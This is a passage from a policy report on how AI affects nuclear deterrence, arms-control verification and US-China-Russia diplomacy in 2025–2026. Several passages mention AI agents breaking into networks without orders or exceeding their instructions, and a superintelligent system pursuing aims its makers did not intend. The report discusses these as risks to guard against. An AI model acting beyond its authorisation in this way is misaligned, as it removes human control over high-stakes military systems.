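Britain and France have both promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like the American promises, these cover only each country's own use of AI. Outside researchers have often focused on countries' own use too. The European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command* (2023) is one of four bibliographies on Chinese, French, Russian and British views of AI in nuclear decision-making. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project, so at least one office in Washington wanted to know what other nuclear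 powers thought.

Better submarine detection would threaten Britain more than France, because Britain relies solely on submarines to deliver nuclear weapons and normally has one on patrol, while France also has nuclear-armed aircraft. Britain is buying nuclear-capable aircraft, but they will carry American bombs and depend on American consent, so they could not fully replace a submarine that an enemy had found.

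## Verification, and what governments have agreed so far

A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate can build more weapons or ask its rivals to accept limits. Agreed limits are usually cheaper than an arms race and less dangerous than sabotage. But a government will rely on them only if it can detect cheating early enough to respond, and AI could make cheating harder to detect.

### How states check a nuclear agreement

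Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, with a serial number for each missile and bomber. Between lists, they notified each other of changes. Each side could compare this information with its satellite images, and the treaty forbade interfering with the other's satellites.

Inspectors could also make up to 18 visits a year. On ten of these, they could go to bases with deployed weapons, pick a missile and count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

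Inspectors don't need to see every missile, because a state that cheats can't predict which ones they will choose. If a state secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of these missiles, and 20 checks over two years would have an 88 per cent chance. But no inspections took place under New START after March 2020, first because of the pandemic and then because Russia refused them.

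This system suits missiles because they are large, expensive and slow to build. A country that has 400 this month will have roughly 400 next month. A country can also prove that it has destroyed a weapon. Under an earlier treaty, the United States cut up old B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to see.

### Why AI is harder to check

Software has none of these advantages. Someone can copy an AI model in minutes, so counting copies reveals little, and deleting one in front of an inspector doesn't show that no others remain. A datacentre used to design medicines looks the same from above as one used to design submarine detectors. If its researchers found a much better method, the building would look the same and might not use more electricity.

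AI also weakens older agreements that limit the number of weapons. Under a treaty limiting each side to 200 interceptors, one side could use new software to double the effectiveness of its interceptors without changing the number inspectors count. That count would then be a less useful guide to whether either side could still retaliate.

Evidence of compliance can also help an enemy plan an attack. START I, signed in 1991, let each side ask the other to open garage roofs and display its mobile launchers to satellites. This was tolerable because the launchers could drive away afterwards. If an enemy's AI could combine many such displays with other data to predict where launchers go, the displays would be more dangerous. China would find such displays especially hard to accept, since Chinese military researchers already fear that American AI could locate their missiles.

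The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but that this openness may also give the other side a military advantage. AI can extract more from any piece of information, so it can make cheating easier to detect and also increase the military advantage.

### How AI could help inspectors

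AI could compare a country's declarations with years of satellite images and point out a new fence, a missing launcher or an unexplained road. It could also search shipping records and technical papers in many languages. Inspection agencies have few analysts, and powerful AI could do the work of as many more as they wanted.

Inspectors also need much less accuracy than an attacker. Suppose a state has hidden 30 missiles in breach of a treaty, and AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each one. Inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would expose the cheating. An attacker would have to find all 30, and even with a 90 per cent chance of finding each missile, it would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. AI might therefore help enforce a treaty long before it could help disarm a state.

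The accused government could still claim that the AI was wrong or the images were fake, so a human inspector would usually have to visit the site. The country under inspection would also worry about the software improving, because a program that finds one hidden missile today may find most of them in a few years.

A more ambitious idea is to use AI as the inspector. Both governments could give it secret data on a sealed computer, which would report only whether they were keeping the agreement. This would ease the conflict between openness and security if both sides trusted the machine. But a hidden flaw could make it miss cheating or leak the secrets, and each government would suspect the other of planting one. They would have to jointly examine the hardware and software before using it, and AI that is good at hiding flaws would make that harder.

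### Counting datacentres and chips

A state can observe some of what a rival needs to build powerful AI. A large datacentre uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could try to record each chip at the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could limit secret work. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips running for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need about five and a half years. But if better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a site that started two years later could train the model in about seven months with the same number of chips. An agreement based on computing power would therefore need to lower its limits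 regularly, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the agreement.

Counting chips also gives a rough upper limit on the size of a "country of geniuses". If each copy of the AI needs ten chips, a million chips can run at most 100,000 copies at once. More efficient software would raise that limit even with the same number of chips.

Inspectors would need the developer's help to check a particular training run. The chips could save a digital fingerprint of the model at intervals, and the developer could keep a record of the data and instructions it used between them. An inspector could then choose a short stretch at random, rerun it and see whether the result matched the next fingerprint. This could catch a developer who lied about a declared run, but not one who trained a model on undeclared chips or later improved a permitted model in a prohibited way.

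Current US policy makes a shared count of chips harder. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, Washington will learn less about China's computing power from Nvidia's sales records. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also tightened rules on Chinese organisations' use of chips in overseas datacentres. Renting chips abroad also complicates verification, because a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it.

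### The promise that a human will decide

The promise that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control director, told ChinaTalk that making the promise meaningful would require each side to understand how the other was building AI into its armed forces, which both keep secret.

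Even a full tour of a command post might not let inspectors verify human control. They could watch an officer turn a key but could not tell how the officer would behave in a real crisis. The officer might have 20 seconds to approve a single option chosen by software, and the government could still truthfully say that a human had made the decision.

It is also unclear what the promise covers. Chris McGuire, Vaddi's former colleague, thinks AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. He expects that once a nuclear war had begun, leaders would delegate many later decisions, perhaps some of them to AI. Vaddi describes a future president who approves a general plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the targets. That might technically keep the promise,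 but many people would think it violated the promise's intent.

Inspectors could check a physical safeguard, such as a switch that a person has to close before a launch order can leave the building. But engineers could bypass it after the inspectors left, and no government wants a rival's specialists studying its launch circuits.

Even without inspections, leaders have a reason to keep this promise, because few want to give up control over whether their country starts a nuclear war. That reason is strong in peacetime but would be weaker in a crisis if a government feared that an attack was about to kill its leaders. No outsider could see that government switch on an automated system.

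### The statement in Lima

Governments began with statements of intent. In January 2022 China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). They did not yet agree on a role for humans in launch decisions. Later that year the United States promised to keep humans involved in those decisions, and Britain and France followed. Vaddi says American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China.

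China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the talks covered the risks of AI and its global governance. The talks were not thought to have dealt with nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. The White House reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary included the same point. The two presidents also called for caution in developing military AI. Neither side explained how it would keep the promise or check the other's conduct.

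The statement contains no obligation that either side could accuse the other of breaking. Vaddi, who worked for the government that obtained it, "wouldn't call it an agreement", though he counts it as a success in US-China arms control when the same sentence appears in both countries' accounts of a meeting. His description seems more accurate than that of Tsinghua CISS, which calls the statement a clear red line.

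No official talks on AI's role in nuclear decisions followed, according to Clubic's summary of the *New York Times* review of Chinese studies. China had consulted the United States separately on nuclear arms control in 2023, but had already suspended those talks in 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the news site Lebanon24's summary of an analysis in Responsible Statecraft.

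### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

Diplomacy on AI resumed under Trump. In Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese official confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. The United States was also pursuing nuclear talks and had given Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear powers detailed proposals for possible first steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

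The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026) that when Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. They still agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Washington calls the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026), while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

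Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

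The channel is the most practical result so far. It addresses the danger that an AI agent might break into a military network without orders, and either side could test it with a call. It ranks near the top of this report's scale of seriousness as a response to AI incidents, because it changes what each government asks of the other. It doesn't show that either government expects powerful AI to threaten the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

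### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Three of the four points in their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), are about reforming the United Nations, supplying more fuel and restraining the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration contains no timetable or means of verification and doesn't mention AI.

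*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the American, Russian and Chinese governments published nearly identical versions of the declaration, differing mainly in the order of the names. President Reagan used the same words about nuclear war in his 1984 State of the Union address, and all three countries endorsed them in 2022.

The three-way dialogue is new. China had long refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that China still wants both countries to cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits. Talking about risks lets China take part without giving up that position. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no plans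 for arms control negotiations. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply.

Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges, open lines of communication and ways to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The other leaders did not adopt these proposals in the declaration. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in contact.

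### Did the leaders discuss AI in nuclear command?

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen that day, which explains some of the disagreement between reports. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump không thu được nhiều từ cuộc gặp*, reported that the three leaders said almost nothing about AI. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, wrote that they had promised to cooperate on AI, but the official text does not include that promise.

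According to the Chinese account of the two-way meeting, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carries this wording from Xinhua, and HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* has much the same version. The account is an official record of what Xi proposed, but it doesn't say that Trump agreed, and the quoted passage doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

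The claim of an agreement on military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He separately described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

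Trump's remarks were vaguer. He said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). On the day of the summit, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had described him as opposed to global rules. He may accept an arrangement with China alone, or he may not have settled on a position.

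Bessent's version would cover nuclear launch, which is plainly a "major military action", but none of these accounts quotes anyone saying that the leaders discussed AI in nuclear command. The official texts support only a nuclear dialogue among three countries and a Chinese call for human control of AI. An understanding on military AI is plausible because it resembles both that call and the Lima statement, but so far the only direct evidence for it is an American official's interview.

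Bessent's wording would also be hard to apply. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's automatic defence against missiles, which may have to fire before anyone can approve it. "Major" actions would leave out many uses of AI, but each government could decide what was major. Secretary Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, so the Pentagon is unlikely to accept the broader reading. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military's use of AI. Congress had not passed them, but a law would be easier for Americans to enforce than a remark after a summit.

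### The US-China experts' proposals

More precise proposals came from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's security centre have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes two September papers by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai.

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-assisted cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network or other strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting energy, finance and healthcare, agreeing on a definition of "meaningful human control",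 and opening a military hotline for AI incidents.

| Proposal | What the other side could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use decided by AI | Published laws and orders | Real procedures in a crisis |
| No autonomous cyberattack on nuclear command | Some attacks, after discovering them | Whether a human ordered the attack |
| Protection for energy, finance and healthcare | Damage, and sometimes who caused it | Access gained in advance but not yet used |
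| Shared definition of human control | Whether the texts match | Whether officers follow them |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Whether someone answers a test call | Whether the caller is telling the truth |

Sisson's rule would forbid an AI from breaking into a nuclear network without permission but allow the same intrusion if a human ordered it, which would be far more alarming. If the United States discovered Chinese software in its nuclear network, China could claim that an AI had put it there without permission, even though that would mean admitting to a breach of the rule. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would be simpler, because the victim would not need to know whether a human or an AI had made the decision. It would also be harder to negotiate, since both militaries may want to keep the option of such attacks.

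Jiang's definition would be useful even without inspections. Agreed minimums, such as two independent sources of warning and a set time for human review, would at least let officials ask specific questions and notice evasive answers. But an enemy could use a fixed review time to estimate how long a response would take.

The hotline is the easiest proposal to test but the least certain to work in an emergency. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks Chinese officers will not talk until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. OpenAI needed about a week to identify its own agents in the July attack on Hugging Face. A useful hotline would therefore need officers who are allowed to say that an incident is still under investigation.

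The caller could make the message more believable by naming the computers its stray AI was using and explaining how to shut the AI out. A government that had planned the attack would be reluctant to share that information, because it would lose its access. This would not be conclusive, since an attacker might give up one way in and keep another.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry could take them up, because it is responsible for AI as well as nuclear weapons. In Washington, that responsibility is spread across several departments. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could affect strategic stability and make miscalculation more likely.

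### Perry World House's approach

In November 2026 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed using governments' interest in AI safety to restart work on nuclear risks. It doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers. It also notes that governments have disavowed launch decisions by AI but have not formally renounced them. It has begun a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept, soon and in the longer term.

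Perry World House thinks critics exaggerate how quickly AI would make an agreement obsolete. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so rules written now could still matter once they have absorbed it. This is reasonable for nuclear command, where certification is slow, but less reassuring about other military uses, given how quickly Pentagon staff took up GenAI.mil. Slow adoption inside nuclear forces also would not stop a rival's researchers from discovering a better submarine sensor.

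The centre also argues that AI's commercial origins could help, because an agreement could refer to existing public testing standards without exposing secret programmes. The United States and China could easily check each other's results if both ran an agreed test on the same commercial model. They could not easily confirm that a military version behaved the same way, since its owner could retrain it after the test.

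A modest agreement could therefore begin with regular test calls on the incident channel, published definitions, and joint tests of commercial models, since each side can check all three. Responsible Statecraft's analysis also recommends emergency channels that the three powers test regularly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use that meeting to set a date for the first test call, which would not require either country to reveal where its missiles are.

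## Arguments for and against treating AI as a matter of strategic stability

Treating AI as a matter of strategic stability means making the people who plan nuclear forces responsible for monitoring it, as they already monitor a rival's missile defences, and letting their findings influence what the country builds and what it says to other nuclear powers. A government can do this without believing that AI will ever be able to find submarines. The alternative is to leave AI to the officials who buy software, protect networks and fund research. A defence ministry could then become very good at using AI while nobody was responsible for assessing how a rival's AI might affect its submarines.

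Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether nuclear retaliation still works matters more than who gets AGI first. If it does, the winner cannot rule the world, because the loser can still defend its own territory. If it doesn't, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened states may take desperate measures such as rigging their missiles to launch automatically. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. They themselves warn against imagining an AI for which nothing is too difficult.

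### Slow weapons and fast science

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) base their case on the expectation that AI will speed up science without speeding up the building of weapons. Scientific progress determines what an enemy can do against a country's weapons, and in their account defence planners have relied on the two advancing at roughly the same pace. Work on the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even a modest change to a warhead usually takes ten years. If science ran 3.3 times as fast, as in the earlier example, it would advance in those ten years as far as it would have in 33 years at the old rate.

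Generous and colleagues offer evidence that such jumps happen. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, predictions would not have reached the accuracy that an AI system, AlphaFold, soon achieved until the 2070s. Researchers also used AI to identify nearly 400,000 new stable materials, equal to 160 years of discoveries at the field's earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. But Generous and colleagues chose these examples after AI had succeeded, and a list that included fields where AI made little difference might make such jumps look less common. Researchers in both fields could also train AI on large public databases, and nobody has a similar database for Russian submarines. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine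 American military superiority.

The argument about cost is more original. Suppose six specialists, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for breaking a code. Each idea costs about $1.4 million. AI can generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. An AI attempt is then worth making even if it is nearly five million times less likely to succeed than the specialists' idea.

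This works only where checking an answer is cheap. Generous and colleagues include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the suitable problems, which is doubtful because a new detector has to be tested at sea. If each trial cost $1 million, an AI idea would have to be about two-fifths as likely to work as one from the specialists to be equally good value. Their argument is therefore much stronger for codebreaking and finding software flaws, which threaten command networks, than for detecting submarines.

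### Scientists, strategists and a national commission

Scientists who knew what nuclear weapons could do helped develop deterrence theory in the 1940s and 1950s, and Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI think AI laboratories should now play a similar role. Shaw and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recall that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter changed American policy in the 1950s by asking how vulnerable the country's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, were to a Soviet first strike. They find it unclear whether today's leaders pay enough attention to how new technology affects that vulnerability.

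NTI wants Congress to create a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation, with its own staff and money. Its members would come from nuclear security and several fields of new technology. They would recommend technologies to develop, diplomatic approaches and partnerships with companies, and would have to examine weaknesses in networks and the workforce that runs the nuclear forces. They could build on a completed, classified "fail-safe" review of the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, which Congress ordered in the fiscal 2022 defence act.

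The model for the new commission is an earlier one on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In March 2021 it urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had not mentioned AI, but the 2022 review contained a promise to keep a human "in the loop", for which Shaw and colleagues credit the commission. Even if they are right, the promise cost almost nothing, so it is weak evidence that a new commission could redirect a modernisation programme that they expect to cost $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

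The commission would also be slow, reporting around the end of 2028 if Congress created it in the next defence act and gave it two years. But it would have its own staff and an instruction to consider nuclear forces, neither of which Congress gave the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee.

### Beliefs that need not be true

A state that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable to attack may build more of them or prepare to launch on warning. The Chinese estimate of 90 seconds for an American launch decision could have this effect even if it is far too low. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, calls the wide uncertainty about AI's effects a source of strategic risk in itself.

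Uncertainty can also make war less likely. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, points out in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that doubt about the nuclear balance may encourage arms racing and aggressive spying but also discourage a first strike. The effect depends largely on who is uncertain, because a defender that doubts its submarines are safe may act rashly, while an attacker that doubts its sensors will probably hold back.

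A ministry therefore needs to know what its rivals believe about AI, even where its own engineers think those beliefs are wrong. Software buyers and network engineers are unlikely to find this out. Intelligence analysts and diplomats who understand nuclear strategy should do this work, which is a good reason to add AI to the issues they cover.

### More urgent problems

The simplest objection is that nuclear staff are busy, as Pranay Vaddi found when he raised AI with them during the Biden administration. Most technologies that people fear will overturn deterrence never do, and officials who tried to address all of them would neglect missiles that already exist.

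Generous and colleagues think countries are unprepared partly because of this reluctance to spend scarce resources on threats that may never materialise. A better reply to the objection is that AI matters most in the modernisation programmes occupying these staff. Engineers are now settling designs that will have to work for decades, and changing a drawing costs much less than changing a finished submarine. Money is probably not the main constraint, since a few analysts cost almost nothing compared with a new class of submarine. Senior officials' attention is much scarcer. The objection therefore counts against a large reorganisation, but much less against a small permanent team that goes to senior officials only when it finds a problem.

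### How quickly armed forces adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is more like electricity than a sudden superhuman power. They divide its progress into three stages, which a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell illustrates with an example from law: creating a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use it widely is diffusion. Most of the recent progress in AI has been invention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

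If this is right, the threat to a country's ability to retaliate should develop slowly. Even after someone invented a program that recognises submarines in sonar recordings, a navy would have to turn it into a working system, install it across a fleet, train crews and learn what to do when it was wrong. A disarming strike is an enormous organisational task as well as an engineering one. This fits Richard Danzig's view that adoption matters more than the technology.

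Attackers don't always have to wait for this process. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that somebody who misuses AI can cause harm without reorganising an army first. The danger then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tool. They are fairly optimistic, because programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and defenders, who have better access to their own systems, have used them well. But they also say that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Online shops recovered from that period, but a nuclear command network might not survive even a short period in which attackers have the advantage.

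Slow adoption also delays the defender. A navy that needs ten years to adopt a new decoy gains little if its enemy needs eight years to adopt a new sensor. AI's effects also may not stay gradual; *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts only that they may be gradual "at first".

The two sides are closer on nuclear weapons than one would think from their slogans. Narayanan told Persuasion, an online magazine, that policymakers should take AI seriously but that he disputes claims of a transformation within a year or two. A submarine that enters service in the 2030s may still be on patrol in the 2070s, so a navy has reason to plan for AI's effects even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that those effects will take decades.

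### Lessons from the bomb

Writers on AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *AI*, Upadhyaya (2026) writes that AI systems past certain thresholds begin to resemble nuclear technology, advanced cryptography or space infrastructure. Governments handle these three very differently. For example, they guard nuclear material closely, while anyone can download strong encryption.

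Rehman weighs the nuclear comparison more carefully in his essay for the Modern War Institute. He thinks Cold War theory is still the best body of thought about mutual vulnerability, escalation and technological surprise, so officials should read it. But he finds several ways in which the comparison misleads:

- **Detection.** After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from it on paper filters, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the results. No filter will detect the first superintelligence, and even its makers may take a while to recognise it.
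- **Speed.** Everyone could see what the bomb did to Hiroshima. A powerful general technology may take years to change much, as electricity did.
- **Ownership.** Scientists built the first bombs in isolation under government control, while companies lead AI development and often publish their models.
- **Control.** A bomb has no aims of its own. A superintelligent system might not do what its makers want, especially if an enemy feeds it false data.

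Kapoor and Narayanan add that non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI and think rival states can match the leading models within months. If so, restricting AI would gain very little time compared with the years a navy needs to replace a submarine. But a lead of a few months would also be too short for the kind of disarming attack Pimpale describes. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House essay collection, likewise finds traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

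These objections are sound against the claim that AI is like nuclear weapons, but they don't refute the claim that AI could affect nuclear deterrence. Satellites are nothing like nuclear weapons either, yet nuclear planners have had to think about them for decades. Generous and colleagues blur the two claims when they expect AI to require changes as sweeping as those of the early nuclear era, which included new alliances of science and government, arms control treaties and civil defence. Rehman's conclusion is more modest and fits the engineering evidence better. He expects AI to sometimes help those who hide weapons and sometimes those who look for them, and to "accelerate and distort" deterrence without ending it.

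### Talking a race into existence

If officials say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, rivals have reason to hurry, and their hurry then seems to confirm the claim. This can happen even if neither government has good evidence about AI. Frelinger and Mueller's warning against an all-out race and strategists' fears of preventive attack both rest on such beliefs. Rehman advises American officials to tone down claims about AI "Wunderwaffen", or wonder weapons, because he worries that such claims could intensify a nuclear competition with both Russia and China that the United States may no longer have the money or industry to dominate.

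This objection applies to some ways of talking about AI and deterrence more than others. Trump's statement to the United Nations that "Whoever wins super intelligence, wins" encourages a race. Goldstein and Salib make nearly the opposite point. They think a country that loses the race can still protect itself if it keeps its ability to retaliate. It would lose much of its influence abroad, because the winner could win wars through its allies in places where the loser would not risk a nuclear war. That is a serious loss, but a government is less likely to risk everything to avoid it than to avoid conquest.

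Even careful officials could cause alarm by publicly studying whether AI can find submarines, because every rival would learn that the question is open. A ministry could reduce the harm by keeping the technical findings secret while saying publicly that it wants both sides' retaliatory forces to remain secure. Rivals might not believe the ministry, particularly if its country's navy was spending heavily on finding their submarines.

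### Warnings from companies that sell AI

Many of the warnings come from companies with something to gain, including Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI, which sells AI to governments, calls on AI laboratories, governments and civil society to work together on sensitive uses of AI in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues more generally that companies' commercial incentives will affect American security interests, including the reliability of AI systems and the prevention of misuse.

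The sources are also less independent than they look. Jason Pruet co-wrote both the Los Alamos paper and OpenAI's. In the Los Alamos paper, Generous and colleagues ask for an "AI Factory for Defense Science" at the national laboratories, and in OpenAI's, Pruet and colleagues ask for a larger role for AI companies. Each proposal would benefit the institution behind it. Generous and colleagues also call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are, or soon will be, using AI to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but give no evidence.

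AI companies may be right even though they have a commercial interest in their claims, and people with no AI to sell have reached similar conclusions. Participants in the Canadian workshop that CIGI reported on concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Officials can also separate the companies' claims about what AI can do from their claims about its military effects. OpenAI knows a great deal about what its models can do in mathematics or hacking, and outsiders such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test those models. But OpenAI has no special knowledge of how sound travels under the Arctic ice. A ministry should therefore use the companies' evidence about AI and rely on its own engineers to judge what AI means for submarines.

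Closer cooperation between AI companies and the government would make this separation harder. Rehman cites a proposal by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre in which companies would give the government earlier access to their models in return for intelligence, computing resources or sites with power supplies. The government would learn about new models sooner, but from companies that depended on it for this help.

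### What a defence ministry could do in 2027

The table compares what a ministry might do next year under each view. The entries are inferences from the arguments above, because nobody has published such a list.

| Step | AI as a matter of strategic stability | AI as a normal technology | Other problems first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study whether submarines and mobile missiles can still hide | Every year, with AI scientists | As part of ordinary reviews of new sensors | At the next scheduled review |
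| Set warning indicators | For research advances and new equipment | For new equipment and trained units | None |
| Hold exercises with AI laboratories | Often, with nuclear commanders | Mainly to test network defences | None |
| Use AI to find flaws in command networks | Yes | Yes, as the first priority | At the normal pace of modernisation |
| Design new weapons as a hedge | Some supporters would | No | No |

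A study of submarine survival is worth funding on almost any view of AI's future because it is cheap. Suppose the study costs $10 million and an early warning would save $10 billion in later repairs and redesign. The study is then worth its cost if it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of producing that warning. A $5 billion weapon that could save the same amount would need more than a one in two chance of doing so. People who disagree strongly about the future of AI can therefore agree to fund the study even if they disagree about the weapon.

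Warning indicators need more thought. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output a country can sustain at a given quality, and how long it would take to redirect its computing power to a national purpose. The second measure can matter more in a crisis. A country with ten units of computing power that needs a year to redirect them would have less available in a six-month crisis than a country with four units that needs a month. Neither measure shows whether a country has built a working sensor.

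A country with mobile missiles may only need to watch for new equipment, because it can build decoys and covered roads faster than a rival can put up tracking satellites. Protecting submarines requires earlier warning. By Pimpale's estimates, a navy would be one to five years late if it waited to begin a new class of submarine until a rival started building a system to find the old ones. The navy would also have to watch research, for example by testing each new generation of AI on the navy's own sonar recordings and deciding in advance what result would make it change its patrols.

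Several specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed want AI laboratories to take part in frequent war games, so that companies learn what a conflict might involve and officials learn what the companies can do. In one useful exercise, a laboratory's best model could use commercial data on submarine crews, such as phone records and purchases, to try to predict when a submarine will sail. One interviewee, the physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, proposed planting fictitious launch officers in commercial databases, an idea that doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. If someone began sending these invented people tailored messages, the military would know that an enemy was targeting the real ones.

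Repairing command networks has equally wide support. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this kind of resilience to restrictions on AI, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, though it rejects their premise. Kapoor and Narayanan say that both camps also accept transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government has taken no concrete action on them. Frelinger and Mueller similarly recommend measures that avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

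The two views differ on new weapons. Generous and colleagues doubt that engineers can always fix the weaknesses that AI discovers in today's forces. They propose preparing many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but chose not to deploy, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race. A ministry could limit that risk by updating the designs now and waiting to build the weapons until its own tests showed that submarines were becoming easier to find. It would have to be confident that it could finish them before a rival could use the same discovery.
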